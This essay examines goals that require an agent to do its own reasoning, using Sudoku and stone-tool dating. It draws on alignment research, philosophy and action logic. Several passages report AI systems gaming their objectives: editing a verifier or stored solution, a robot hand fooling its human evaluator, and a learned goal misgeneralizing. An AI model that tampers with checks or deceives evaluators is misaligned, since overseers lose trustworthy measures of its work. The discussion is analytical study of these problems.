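# Goals that require an agent to do its own reasoning

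## Asking for the reasoning as well as the answer

Most goals that people set for machines or each other concern a result. A courier has done the job once the parcel arrives, whatever the route. Some goals, such as those of a school exam, also require the agent (a person or an AI system) to do the thinking itself, so a correct answer obtained some other way does not count. Philosophers, cryptographers and researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) have each worked on parts of this subject, but they share no name for it. The working term here is "own-reasoning goal", meaning a goal that an agent meets only by doing the specified reasoning itself. An outcome goal is met once the result exists, however it came about.

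Sudoku is one of two tasks that show the difference. The solver fills in a partly completed nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Competition grids have a single valid completion unless the organisers announce otherwise, according to Logic Masters India's site for the 2017 world championships. Anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two, even if they can't solve one.

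The other task is to work out how a stone tool got into a layer of sediment. Someone may have dropped it while the layer was forming, or it may have slipped down later from a younger layer through a crack or an animal's burrow. Archaeologists estimate the age of the layer from iron-bearing minerals, which preserve the polarity of the earth's magnetic field at the time, but the tool is the same age only if it arrived as the layer formed. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, uses the dating of early stone tools as an example of a conclusion that people trust because of the reasoning behind it. There is no known correct answer to check against, and a coin toss will be right half the time.

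An agent with either task before it has six routes to an answer that a grader will accept.

| Route | The Sudoku | The stone tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reason it out | Deduce each empty cell from the digits around it | Weigh the evidence for each mechanism, such as old burrows in the layer |
| Look it up | Copy the solution from the back of the book | Repeat the verdict of a published excavation report |
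| Ask another system | Send the grid to another AI model | Put the question to another AI model |
| Write and run a solver | Run a program that tries digits until the grid is consistent | Run a simulation of how objects move through sediment |
| Use a subagent or copy | Start a second instance of itself and return that instance's grid | Direct a second instance to study the evidence and return its verdict |
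| Alter the check | Overwrite the stored solution with the grid it submitted | Edit the reference verdict, or mislead the grader |

Every route except altering the check ends, when it works, in a correct grid or a true verdict, and so satisfies an outcome goal. Altering the check leaves the grid as wrong as it was. The score may rise all the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training by reward, gives the usual form of an outcome reward:

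$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $y$ is the final answer, and the reward is 1 if the verifier returns "correct" and 0 if it does not. The formula has no term for how the agent reached $y$. If the agent can change the verifier, it can get the reward even when $y$ is wrong. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this reward tampering in *Specification gaming*. They trace it to designers commonly assuming that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. That assumption holds in a sealed simulation but fails in the real world, where a reward function is a file on a computer and a preference is a state of someone's mind, and the agent might be able to change either.

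Asking another system, running a solver and using a subagent (an agent that the original one creates or directs) are all forms of delegation, in the broad sense of getting the work done by another person, program, copy or agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use the word more narrowly. For them delegation involves a transfer of authority and responsibility, and it normally concerns tasks too complex for a mere subroutine, so a call to a small Sudoku program would hardly qualify. The broad sense fits better here, because the issue is who did the reasoning and not who answers for it. Their account of the choice is useful, though. An agent can do the task alone, pass it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, pass it to another agent that it has reason to trust, or try one that it has never worked with, and each option has its own expected cost and level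 of confidence. For an agent with an outcome goal that is a perfectly sensible way to choose. An own-reasoning goal strikes out every option but the first, cheap or not. (An agent that writes its own solver has plainly done some reasoning, and what it takes to have solved something oneself needs a longer answer.)

### Why the route might matter

A designer who wants to test ability cares how an agent reached its answer, because a test uses one answer to predict others. An agent that deduced this grid can probably deduce the next, but one that copied it from the book may not be able to solve another without it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such models, lists memorization, spurious correlation and chains of reasoning whose errors happen to cancel among the ways to reach a correct final answer. A designer who measures only accuracy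 cannot distinguish any of these from sound reasoning. The problem is worse for the stone tool than for the grid, because a verdict with only two possible values gives very little information about the ability behind it.

The reasoning can also matter because it gives people grounds for believing the answer. When they cannot observe whether similar answers turned out well, they have to judge the work. Ought describes someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or harm. That person might define the question, search for papers, exclude every study that looked at the wrong population or was not a randomised trial (or a meta-analysis of such trials), and summarise the rest. Seeing these steps lets a reader object to a particular one instead of just trusting or distrusting the advice to take the supplements. A reader who wants the reasoning for this purpose has no reason to object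 to delegation, because if a subagent weighed the evidence about the stone tool and set out its grounds in full, those grounds are as good as they would be from anyone else.

Another motive is safety. Ought expects that sufficiently strong optimization will eventually lead a system to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that raises its score more easily than doing the task. In a small, harmless example described by Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator. A designer worried about this must rule out altering the check, and may well want to restrict which other systems the agent can reach. Safety alone is no reason to object to the agent looking up the answer in the back of the puzzle book.

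Finally, some people value the activity itself. Eric Wastl, who makes Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles, says people should not use AI to solve them. He asks whether you would expect to get stronger if you sent a friend to the gym on your behalf. This comparison doesn't distinguish valuing an activity from wanting its effect on you. Strength is an effect on the person who exercises, and a pill that produced the same muscles would provide it. Somebody who does a Sudoku on the train because she enjoys working it out wants the activity, which neither a friend nor a pill could provide.

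### The case for looking only at what an agent does

A respectable tradition in AI holds that attending to how an agent reaches its answer is a mistake, or at least premature. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define an agent by its perceptions and actions. Its actions are what count "in the first instance", and the definition does not require it to think at all. They give three reasons. First, planning and reasoning can then be seen as ways of finding the right thing to do. Second, the definition leaves room for researchers who hold that a system can act well without them. Third, designers stay free to draw the boundaries between subsystems wherever they like.

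Their mathematics carries this through. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each possible history of the environment, and the value of a program $l$ that runs on a machine $M$ in an environment $E$ is

$$V(l, M, E) = U(\textit{effects}(\textit{Agent}(l, M), E))$$

where $\textit{Agent}(l, M)$ is the mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to what it does next, and $\textit{effects}$ is the history of the environment that results. Two programs that implement the same mapping therefore have the same value. Take one program that deduces the Sudoku and another that holds the finished grid in memory. If they write the same digits at the same moments, whatever they perceive, $V$ cannot separate them. Timing does matter to Russell and Subramanian, whose whole subject is the best program that a limited machine can run. But reasoning enters their account as something that takes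 time and improves actions, never as something with a value of its own.

This framework can express part of the goal that an agent do its own reasoning. Sending a message to another AI model is an action, and its effects are part of the environment's history, so a designer can choose a $U$ that penalises it. But no such $U$ can express a preference between deduction and silent recall when the outward conduct is identical. To do that, $U$ would also have to depend on the agent's internal states, which the framework defines but leaves out of $U$.

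Block argues the opposite about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He holds that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour while one is fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently inside. His case rests on an imagined machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but lacks intelligence. Philosophers still dispute what this example proves. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process.

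A designer can mostly stay out of that dispute. Someone who tests ability wants to know how the agent will do on the next grid, and Russell and Subramanian allow for this by averaging an agent's value over many environments. A program with one memorised solution would do badly on that average. The auditor and the safety engineer also treat how an agent reached its answer as evidence about results they cannot yet see. Only someone who values the reasoning for its own sake would still object however good the further results were.

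### The wish, the training signal and the learned goal

Suppose a designer wants an AI system to solve Sudokus by deduction. She cannot put that wish into the system directly, but she can supply a training signal, the score that the training procedure uses to adjust the system. The obvious signal gives a point for each correct grid. The system's learned goal is what it actually pursues after training, when it meets new grids in new surroundings. The wish, the signal and the learned goal can all differ, and the differences have separate causes.

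Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a student who copies homework to get the right answers without learning the material. Another is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. The flip is useless to anyone who wanted a stack, but it shows a researcher comparing learning algorithms that the algorithm works. Similarly, a system that finds the Sudoku solutions in a file earns every available point, and this is a failure only because the designers wanted it to deduce the solutions but didn't specify that.

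Even with a better signal, an agent can still learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that bears closely on whether an agent does its own reasoning. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, so the signal was sound. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The experimenters then replaced the bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe its own losses and could have found the right order with a little exploration. Instead, it kept following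 the bot and lost more and more reward, while steering past obstacles as skilfully as before.

Shah and colleagues make that skill part of their definition of goal misgeneralization. They use the term only when the system can still do the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck, which is a failure of capability. In their sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour can pass for competent pursuit of some task. They don't claim that anything inside the system represents the goal or amounts to a desire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and analyses goals that a network represents internally.

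In another example, the experimenters gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which contains no unknowns, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. It could do the sum, but it had learned to consult the user at least once.

If the Sudoku designer trains a system with no solution files and nobody to ask, the goals "deduce the grid" and "get the correct grid from the easiest source" lead to the same behavior and the same score. The designer can't tell from a perfect record which goal the system has learned. The difference will show only once the system has another source of answers, such as a web browser.

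### How the work is done, and who does it

A designer writing a better objective has to specify two independent things: how the work must be done, for example by deduction or by fairly weighing the evidence for each mechanism, and who must do it.

Process-based objectives address the how. Such an objective judges the steps or method of the work and not, or not only, its result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* the process reward for a solution with $T$ intermediate steps is a sum of separate scores, one for each step:

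$$R_{\text{process}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Each $r_t$ scores the work on the problem up to step $t$. In practice, this kind of objective is not sharply distinct from an outcome objective. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that many test environments that reward only the final result also limit steps or penalize actions, which exposes part of the process.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how a process-based objective can leave open who does the reasoning. Language models wrote out solutions to school arithmetic problems, and human annotators looked for the first major mistake in each, meaning a step that was false or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake was labelled "correct", and the mistake and every step after it "incorrect".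 A second model then learned to predict these labels and score new steps. The labels cover much of how a problem is solved, but a sound step earns the same label whether the model worked it out or got it from someone else. The models did have a little help, since they could decide when to call a calculator, and the labels concerned only whether the steps were right.

Puzzle contests, by contrast, require contestants to do their own reasoning but mark only the answer. In the online Grand Prix of the World Puzzle Federation, participants must solve the puzzles "by themselves". The rules of the 2014 Korean Sudoku and Puzzle Championship rule out help from other people, computers, calculators and similar instruments. Contestants work on paper and type part of the solution, or an answer derived from it, into a form. Their points depend only on that entry, so they may deduce every cell or guess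 and backtrack. The World Puzzle Federation acknowledges that a contestant can submit the correct answer with a mistake in the solution, though it says that organisers usually choose answers that make this unlikely to happen by chance.

Points don't show who solved the puzzles, so the organisers have to enforce that condition by other means. One season, the board of the World Puzzle Federation approached contestants whose scores had raised concerns, and issued two 12-month bans and several warnings before finalising the standings. Contests in a hall have a simpler remedy, which is to ban electronic devices. The organisers of the world Sudoku championship in Philadelphia did this after cheating at a national championship there the year before. One of them, Nick Baxter, told WHYY, the city's public broadcaster, that they had made cheating much harder to detect by allowing devices at the earlier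 event.

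## What it takes to have solved something oneself

Contest organisers can leave the words "by themselves" more or less undefined, because contestants mostly agree about what would break the rule. That agreement doesn't stretch very far. Suppose a contestant saw the finished grid in a magazine a month ago, or a passer-by muttered "row five" while she was stuck. Whether she then solved the Sudoku herself depends on what solving something oneself involves. For an agent that has given a correct answer, there are four candidate conditions:

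- reasoning of the specified kind took place;
- the answer came from that reasoning;
- the answer is correct because of the agent's ability;
- the agent was the one who reasoned.

A solver may deduce half the grid, lose confidence and copy the rest, in which case she has reasoned but the answer didn't come from her reasoning. If she makes two mistakes that cancel out, the answer comes from her reasoning, but her ability doesn't explain why it is correct. If her tutor does everything, she hasn't reasoned at all. Strictly, the requirement that she reason is redundant, because an answer can't come from reasoning that never happened. It is still useful to list it separately, because watching her cover a page with deductions gives much stronger evidence that she reasoned than that the answer came from her reasoning.

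### Five awkward cases

Let the specified reasoning be the deduction of each digit of a Sudoku from the digits around it.

| Case | Did the deduction take place? | Did the answer come from it? | Is the answer correct through the solver's ability? | Did the solver do the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | No | No | No | There was none to do |
| Looks up the answer, then derives it | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
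| Takes a hint | Yes | Yes | Partly, depending on the hint | Mostly |
| Follows another's solution line by line | Yes | Yes | Through her ability to check it | She checked the steps and someone else found them |
| Writes a solver | No, if the program only tries digits | No | Through her ability to program | She reasoned about the program |

A Sudoku solver who guesses can still go on to show that the guess was right. Suppose a cell could hold 4 or 7, and she writes 4 for no reason. If she can then fill the rest of the grid without a contradiction, she has found a valid completion, and because the puzzle has only one, she has also shown that 4 was right. Luck saved her some time, but her answer no longer depends on it. Her answer would have depended on luck if she had entered the 4 in the contest form without finishing the grid. Someone who guesses that the stone tool fell into its layer while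 the layer was forming is in that weaker position, since there is no equivalent of a finished grid to confirm the guess.

Looking up the answer and then deriving it is harder to judge, because the solver does the deduction and ends up with a reason for every digit. Whether she solved the puzzle herself seems to depend on what she would have done if her deduction had disagreed with the book. If she would have hunted for her own mistake until the two matched, her answer comes from the book and the deduction was an exercise. If she would have concluded that the book had a misprint, her answer comes from her own reasoning, though the book may still have shown her where to look.

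Hints vary in how much they give away. The computer scientist Manuel Blum, quoted in *on really trying*, tells a story he heard from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. As a child, Shannon was stuck on a jigsaw puzzle when his brother remarked in passing that he could tell him something. His brother said nothing more, but that was enough for Shannon to solve the puzzle. Blum's moral is that you can always give yourself this hint. Another passage quoted in the paper describes asking exactly the right question, and telling someone that an answer is possible, as a tremendous amount of help. Every printed Sudoku comes with a similar hint, the promise of a single solution, which experienced solvers use to eliminate digits that would allow two. A hint to look at row five gives away more, and "the middle cell is 7" supplies one step of the solution. There is no natural point at which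 the help becomes too much for the solver to have solved the puzzle themselves, so whoever sets the goal has to choose one.

A reader who follows a proof line by line meets all four conditions if the specified reasoning is checking the proof, but not if it is finding the proof. She makes every inference herself, and her belief in the conclusion rests on those inferences. But many valid steps were possible at each line, and someone else chose the ones that led to the conclusion. The instruction "Do the reasoning yourself" is therefore incomplete until the designer decides whether the reasoning includes searching for the right steps.

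The author of a solver has reasoned well about a different problem, which is how to search any grid at all. If the goal had been a method for every Sudoku, she would have met it better than a patient person with a pencil. (Philosophers who argue that a mind can extend into its tools might count some of the program's steps as hers, but that depends on where the agent ends.)

### Success through ability

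Philosophers have studied success through ability closely, mostly to define knowledge. Ernest Sosa's *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) starts with the example of an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. Sosa treats belief as a similar kind of performance. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it shows the believer's competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Apt belief is his basic kind of knowledge. The Sudoku contest would have a case like the two gusts if a solver correctly deduced a 7 but typed a 1 by mistake, and a fault in the form changed it back to a 7.

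Lackey (2007), in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know*, objects that people know many things because someone told them. In her example, Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by happens to know the city well and tells him it is two blocks east. Morris believes him, and surely now knows where the tower is. Yet the passer-by's ability, rather than Morris's, best explains why Morris's belief is true.

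Sosa replies that credit can be partial. A competence can belong to a group, and Morris's belief may be apt because of a social competence to which he contributes only a part. John Greco makes a similar reply in *Achieving Knowledge* (2010) with a footballer who receives a brilliant pass and taps the ball into an open goal. The passer deserves most of the praise, but the scorer still deserves credit for the goal, which he wouldn't if the ball had bounced off his head while he was looking elsewhere. Lackey objects in *Knowledge and Credit* (2009) that this lowers the standard too far. If so small a contribution earns credit, then people whose beliefs are true by luck will often earn it too, and the account was supposed to exclude them.

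None of these philosophers needs to say that Morris worked out where the tower was, and an own-reasoning goal does not depend on whether he deserves credit for knowing it. His case shows that "success through the agent's ability" is too loose a requirement, because an agent that chooses a good informant succeeds partly through its own ability. The designer has to name the ability, such as deducing digits or weighing evidence about sediment. Otherwise, an agent can meet the requirement by asking a competent stranger.

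### Understanding and achievement

Understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as easily as directions do. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a kind of control over the reasons for it. Someone with this control can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons, including in similar but not identical cases. If you tell a sudoku beginner that a cell holds 7 because every other digit already appears in its row, column or box, she can know on your word that this is the explanation. But if she can't spot the same pattern two boxes away, she doesn't understand it, and you can't give her that ability just by telling her something. Hills allows that teaching helps people acquire such abilities.

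Kenneth Boyd replies in *Testifying Understanding* (2017) that in easy cases a hearer does get understanding from being told. That seems right, but the hearer in these cases already has the relevant abilities and lacks only the explanation, so Boyd's reply doesn't show that an agent without those abilities could get understanding this way.

Understanding a solution is a different goal from having solved the problem oneself, because a person can come to understand a solution after copying it. For example, someone might copy a completed puzzle grid, then study it until she could deduce it and others like it. She would then understand the solution without having solved that puzzle herself.

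Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) emphasizes effort. On her account, an achievement consists of a product and a difficult process that competently causes it. Competence requires the agent to have some understanding of how her activity causes the product, which rules out lucky guesses. Difficulty is a matter of effort, so it varies from person to person. An expert who fills in an easy Sudoku grid has solved it herself without achieving much. A novice programmer who struggles for a week to write a program that solves Sudoku has achieved something, even if she has never solved a grid herself.

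### Giving up the easy way

If neither ability nor effort excludes the solver program, something else must, and often it is just a rule. Bernard Suits's analysis of games, published in *The Elements of Sport* (1973) and again in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978), explains how a rule against the easy way can be part of what somebody wants. His short definition of playing a game is a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*). His full definition has four elements.

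The pre-lusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game) is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball in a hole. In a Sudoku, it is a correctly completed grid. The instructions above a newspaper Sudoku usually describe only this goal, not how to reach it.

Lusory means are the permitted ways of pursuing that goal. Suits observes that shooting a boxing opponent would put him down for a count of ten but would not win the match. The Sudoku player may deduce digits from the printed ones and perhaps make pencil notes or try a digit to see what happens.

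Constitutive rules prohibit the most efficient means. For the Sudoku, these are the often unwritten rules against copying the solution, asking someone or running a program. Suits distinguishes them from rules of skill, such as "start with the fullest row". Someone who ignores a rule of skill is still playing, though badly. On Suits's view, someone who breaks a constitutive rule isn't playing at all, so copying the solution doesn't count as solving the Sudoku, even dishonestly.

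A player has the lusory attitude when she accepts these rules just so that the activity they make possible can occur. Someone who deduces every digit only because the solutions page is missing follows the rules but lacks this attitude.

Suits illustrates this last element with a conversation. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a good concert, but a rule forbids him to take the quickest way, through B. He obeys and asks Jones to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he has no particular interest in being at C. He wants to get from A to C without going through B, and to do it before Robinson does. Smith and Jones may take the same route, but only Smith would be better off without the rule. An agent that wants a correct grid but is forbidden to look it up is in Smith's position, so it has a reason to seek an exception. Looking up the grid has no value to an agent that,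 like Jones, wants to reach the result without the shortcut.

*The Grasshopper* also names the kinds of people who only seem to play (summarised in The Marginalian, 2026). Cheats recognise the goal but not the rules, triflers recognise the rules but not the goal, and spoilsports recognise neither. The person who copies the grid is a cheat. A trifler might make good deductions but abandon the grid once the digits formed a pretty pattern.

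A game's designer can choose how strict the rules are, within limits. If they prohibit nothing, there is no game, and if they prohibit too much, nobody can finish. Suits imagines a race in which the runners must stay on the track but the finish line is somewhere off it. Similarly, a Sudoku player who allowed herself only the simplest kind of deduction would be unable to solve some grids. Suits also notes that players of a hard new game often agree to relax its rules. It is sensible to think of hints in this way. Two people who allow each other one hint per grid are playing an easier game, which each can still win.

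Not every own-reasoning goal makes a game. Suits requires rules that exclude more efficient means, and sometimes working the problem out is the most efficient means. A student may also avoid the solutions page because copying would teach her nothing. Suits contrasts ordinary reasons like this one, which concern bad further consequences, with the reasons players have. Inquiry falls somewhere between games and these cases. Huang and Ryall, in *On the Relationship between Philosophy and Game-Playing*, argue that most philosophy is a form of game-playing and that the lusory attitude ultimately determines whether it is. By that test, an archaeologist who refuses to read a colleague's report on the stone tool, purely for the pleasure of working alone, has made a game of her subject. Her verdict may also be worse, since the report could contain evidence she lacks.

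Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, accepts Suits's analysis as a description of one form of play but not as a complete definition, because some role-playing games seem to have no obstacles. He divides players by motive. In achievement play, a person wants to win, either for the sake of winning or for something that follows from it, such as money. In striving play, she takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen once took up racquetball with his spouse for health and enjoyment. If a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably have refused them because they would have unbalanced the matches. Refusing would make no sense for someone who simply wants to win. A striving Sudoku player might likewise decline to learn a technique that made every newspaper grid trivial.

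If Suits is right that winning requires permitted means, a player who wants the win itself can't get it by copying, so she has a reason not to cheat, as a striving player does. A player who wants what follows from winning may lack that reason, because a cheat whom nobody catches can still receive a prize. Striving is complicated because the player must care about finishing while she plays, even though finishing isn't why she started. Camp, discussing Nguyen, points out that taking up an end for an ulterior reason isn't especially unusual, since people knit, kickbox and cook for the sake of health or company. Nguyen thinks games often require more than this, because the player has to become absorbed in the temporary end as though it were final.

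### "I solve it" and "agent number 7 solves it"

Jones wants to reach C before Robinson does. He thinks of the person who is to get there first as himself, and two papers from 1979 explain why a name or a description can't easily capture that.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he is making a mess. He eventually realises that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with a description wouldn't explain why he stopped, since he could believe that the description fits someone without knowing that it fits him.

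In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about which possible world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and this missing knowledge can't be another fact of that kind, since they already know them all. Lewis concludes that the object of a belief or desire is a property one ascribes to oneself, rather than a proposition about how the world is.

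Applied to the Sudoku, the two goals have different contents:

$$G_7 = \{\,w : \text{agent 7 solves the grid in } w\,\}$$

$$G_I = \{\,(w, a) : a \text{ solves the grid in } w\,\}$$

Here $w$ is a possible world and $a$ is an individual who lives in it. $G_7$ is a set of worlds, so in any given world it is satisfied for everyone or for no one. $G_I$ is a set of pairs, and an agent satisfies it only if the pair of its world and itself is in the set. $G_I$ is an indexical goal, which means its content refers to the agent as "I", so another agent's identical success does not satisfy it.

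Suppose agent 7 wrongly believes that it is agent 8. If its goal is $G_7$, that agent 7 solve the grid, it may wait for the other agent to finish or send it notes to help. If its goal is $G_I$, that it solve the grid itself, it starts working on the grid. If both agents have $G_7$, they want the same thing and can cooperate to bring it about. If both have $G_I$, their goals have the same content, but one wants agent 7 to solve the grid and the other wants agent 8 to. The designer's own wish needn't be indexical, since she can want agent 7 to do the work without wanting to do any of it herself.

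In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever dispute this lesson. They argue that "I" has no special role in explaining action, and that Perry simply failed to recognise under one description someone he knew under another, which can also happen when the person is someone else. If they are right, the theory of content may not need Lewis's properties, but an agent that doesn't know its own serial number would still behave differently depending on how its goal refers to it.

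### Why anyone would want this

Someone may want to solve a problem herself for the sake of doing so, rather than to test an ability or to have grounds for believing the answer. Suits thinks people play games to realise capacities that ordinary life gives them little or no chance to use. A good golf swing, for example, exists because golf does and is useless outside it. Nguyen thinks some of the value lies in experiences that only the person acting can have. Anyone can admire an elegant chess move, but the player who finds it also feels that her abilities were just barely enough to find it.

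Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader claim in a 2008 essay, *Living By Your Own Strength*. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes. According to a summary on the LessWrong wiki, part of modern people's alienation comes from relying on tools they don't understand and couldn't make, and reading something in a book is much less fun than discovering it. Yudkowsky accepts that present civilisation depends on specialisation, but he proposes that in a future with power to spare, people could use some of the surplus to become stronger themselves. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he advises anyone imagining a utopia to ask what its inhabitants could do with their own brains, their own bodies, or tools they understand how to build.

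Readers of a later reposting of the essay raised some fair objections. One doubted that the ancestors lived by their own strength at all, since they divided labour between men, women, children and slaves. The same reader pointed out that some people find both discovery and reading awful. Another argued that specialists working together will solve a mysterious crime faster than a lone detective, and that most people would rather buy good tools than make them. The point about specialists is correct if the goal is the outcome of having the crime solved, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to be the one who solves it. The objection that some people dislike discovery and reading is more damaging, because it limits how many people the argument applies to.

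Solving something oneself can be worthwhile even when somebody else already knows the answer. Yudkowsky argues in *Joy in Discovery* that in a large enough universe, someone somewhere already knows the answer to any answerable question. If only the first discoverer could enjoy a discovery, nobody could count on enjoying one, and Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to reject the premise. A discovery can be enjoyable as long as the thing was a mystery to you. This conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the universe, since people enjoy solving a Sudoku even though its setter knows the solution.

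*31 Laws of Fun* claims that an available shortcut makes a challenge feel less real, even to someone who refuses to take it. If so, the goal of solving a problem oneself isn't quite enough to keep the challenge feeling real, and people may also want shortcuts to be out of reach. The effect can't be overwhelming, though, because plenty of people enjoy puzzle books with the solutions at the back.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology can do everything better than people can. The shallow form of the problem this creates is the loss of paid work. In the deep form, exercise and study also lose their practical point, since a machine could supply fitness or knowledge without the effort. One of Bostrom's answers is artificial purpose. People can adopt goals to have something to do, and can make it part of a goal that they achieve it by their own efforts, so that no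 machine, however capable, can do it for them. A sceptic will say that such a purpose is make-believe, because whoever invented the condition can drop it at any moment. Bostrom also looks for purposes that come from relationships and traditions rather than the person's own choice. If your grandmother wants a scarf that you knitted, an identical one made by a machine won't do, and you can't change that by deciding otherwise.

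## Formal ways to say who produced a result

A grandmother can ask for a scarf that you knitted without defining that condition, but someone who builds a similar condition into an AI system's objective has to define it exactly. Three formal tools supply parts of the definition: a logic of agency, a way of scoring an action by only some of its effects, and a test of what an agent intends. Researchers developed all three for other purposes, and each fits the Sudoku example only in part.

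### Seeing to it that the grid is complete

Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff, Ming Xu and others built a logic around the phrase "sees to it that", usually shortened to stit. It represents time as a tree. Each node is a moment with a single past and several possible futures, and a history is one complete path through the tree. *The Logic of Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) explains that an agent usually can't select a single history, but can rule some out by acting. The logic therefore divides the histories through a moment into groups, called choice cells, one for each option the agent has. Anna, who has an unsolved Sudoku, might have three cells: start a solver program, ask Ben to do the puzzle, or go to bed. Her choice settles which cell the future lies in, but usually not which history within that cell.

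Write $H_m$ for the set of histories that pass through moment $m$, $C_a^m(h)$ for agent $a$'s choice cell that contains history $h$, and $[\varphi]_m$ for the histories in $H_m$ on which the statement $\varphi$ is true at $m$. The deliberative operator, dstit, then has this truth condition:

$$(h,m) \models \text{dstit}_a\,\varphi \iff C_a^m(h) \subseteq [\varphi]_m \ \text{ and } \ [\varphi]_m \neq H_m$$

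The positive condition, before "and", is that the agent's choice guarantees $\varphi$ however else things turn out. The negative condition, after "and", is that $\varphi$ could have been false. Without the negative condition, anything Anna did would count as seeing to it that two and two make four. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, credit this operator to Franz von Kutschera and, independently, to John Horty.

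Let $\varphi$ be "the grid will be complete and correct". (The word "will" needs operators for later moments on the same history, such as "next" and "until" in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025).) Suppose that the solver is deterministic, so it always takes the same steps to the same result on the same grid, and that nothing can interrupt it. Then on every history where Anna starts the program, the grid is eventually complete and correct. There are also histories where she goes to bed and the grid stays empty. Both conditions hold, so Anna sees to it that the grid will be complete and correct.

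But Ben can refuse, so some of the histories on which Anna asks him end with an empty grid, and the positive condition fails. It fails even on the history where he completes the puzzle and posts it back.

Anna also cannot see to it that Ben sees to it that the grid will be complete. Belnap and Perloff prove that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something, given a principle they call the independence of agents, on which any choice open to one agent at a moment is compatible with any choice open to another at the same moment. They use a version of the operator in which the choice comes before the result, but the argument is shorter for dstit. Suppose Anna's choice guarantees that Ben sees to it that the grid will be complete. By the negative condition, there is some history on which Ben does not see to it. By independence, there is a second history on which Anna makes her actual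 choice and Ben makes the same choice as on the first. Ben does see to it on the second history, because Anna's choice guarantees it. But whether Ben sees to something depends only on which choice he makes, and he makes the same choice on both histories, so the supposition leads to a contradiction. If Ben decides later than Anna, this argument is unnecessary, because her choice leaves open a branch on which he refuses.

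People do say that one person sees to it that another does something, and Belnap and Perloff look for consistent meanings for such statements, using examples from *The Three Musketeers*. When the Queen orders d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamonds, she sees to it that he has an obligation to retrieve them. Cardinal Richelieu sees to it that a draper either agrees to spy on his wife or returns to his cell, but does not determine which. In other cases, a person sees to it only that someone else's action is highly probable. Anna might do the first to Ben if she employs him, the second if she blackmails him, and the third if she merely knows that he never turns down a puzzle.

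This result may appeal to a designer who wants to discourage delegation, since Anna gets no credit for a grid she obtains from an agent who was free to refuse. But the criterion is whether a correct grid was guaranteed, and an own-reasoning goal needs to establish whether Anna did the thinking. Copying the solution from the back of the book guarantees a correct grid, so Anna also sees to it that the grid is correct when she copies. An AI model that always picks the most probable next word, on hardware that repeats its calculations exactly, is just like the solver if it solves this grid. If the same model picks its words with some randomness, Anna no longer sees to anything by consulting it, though she hasn't solved the puzzle in either case.

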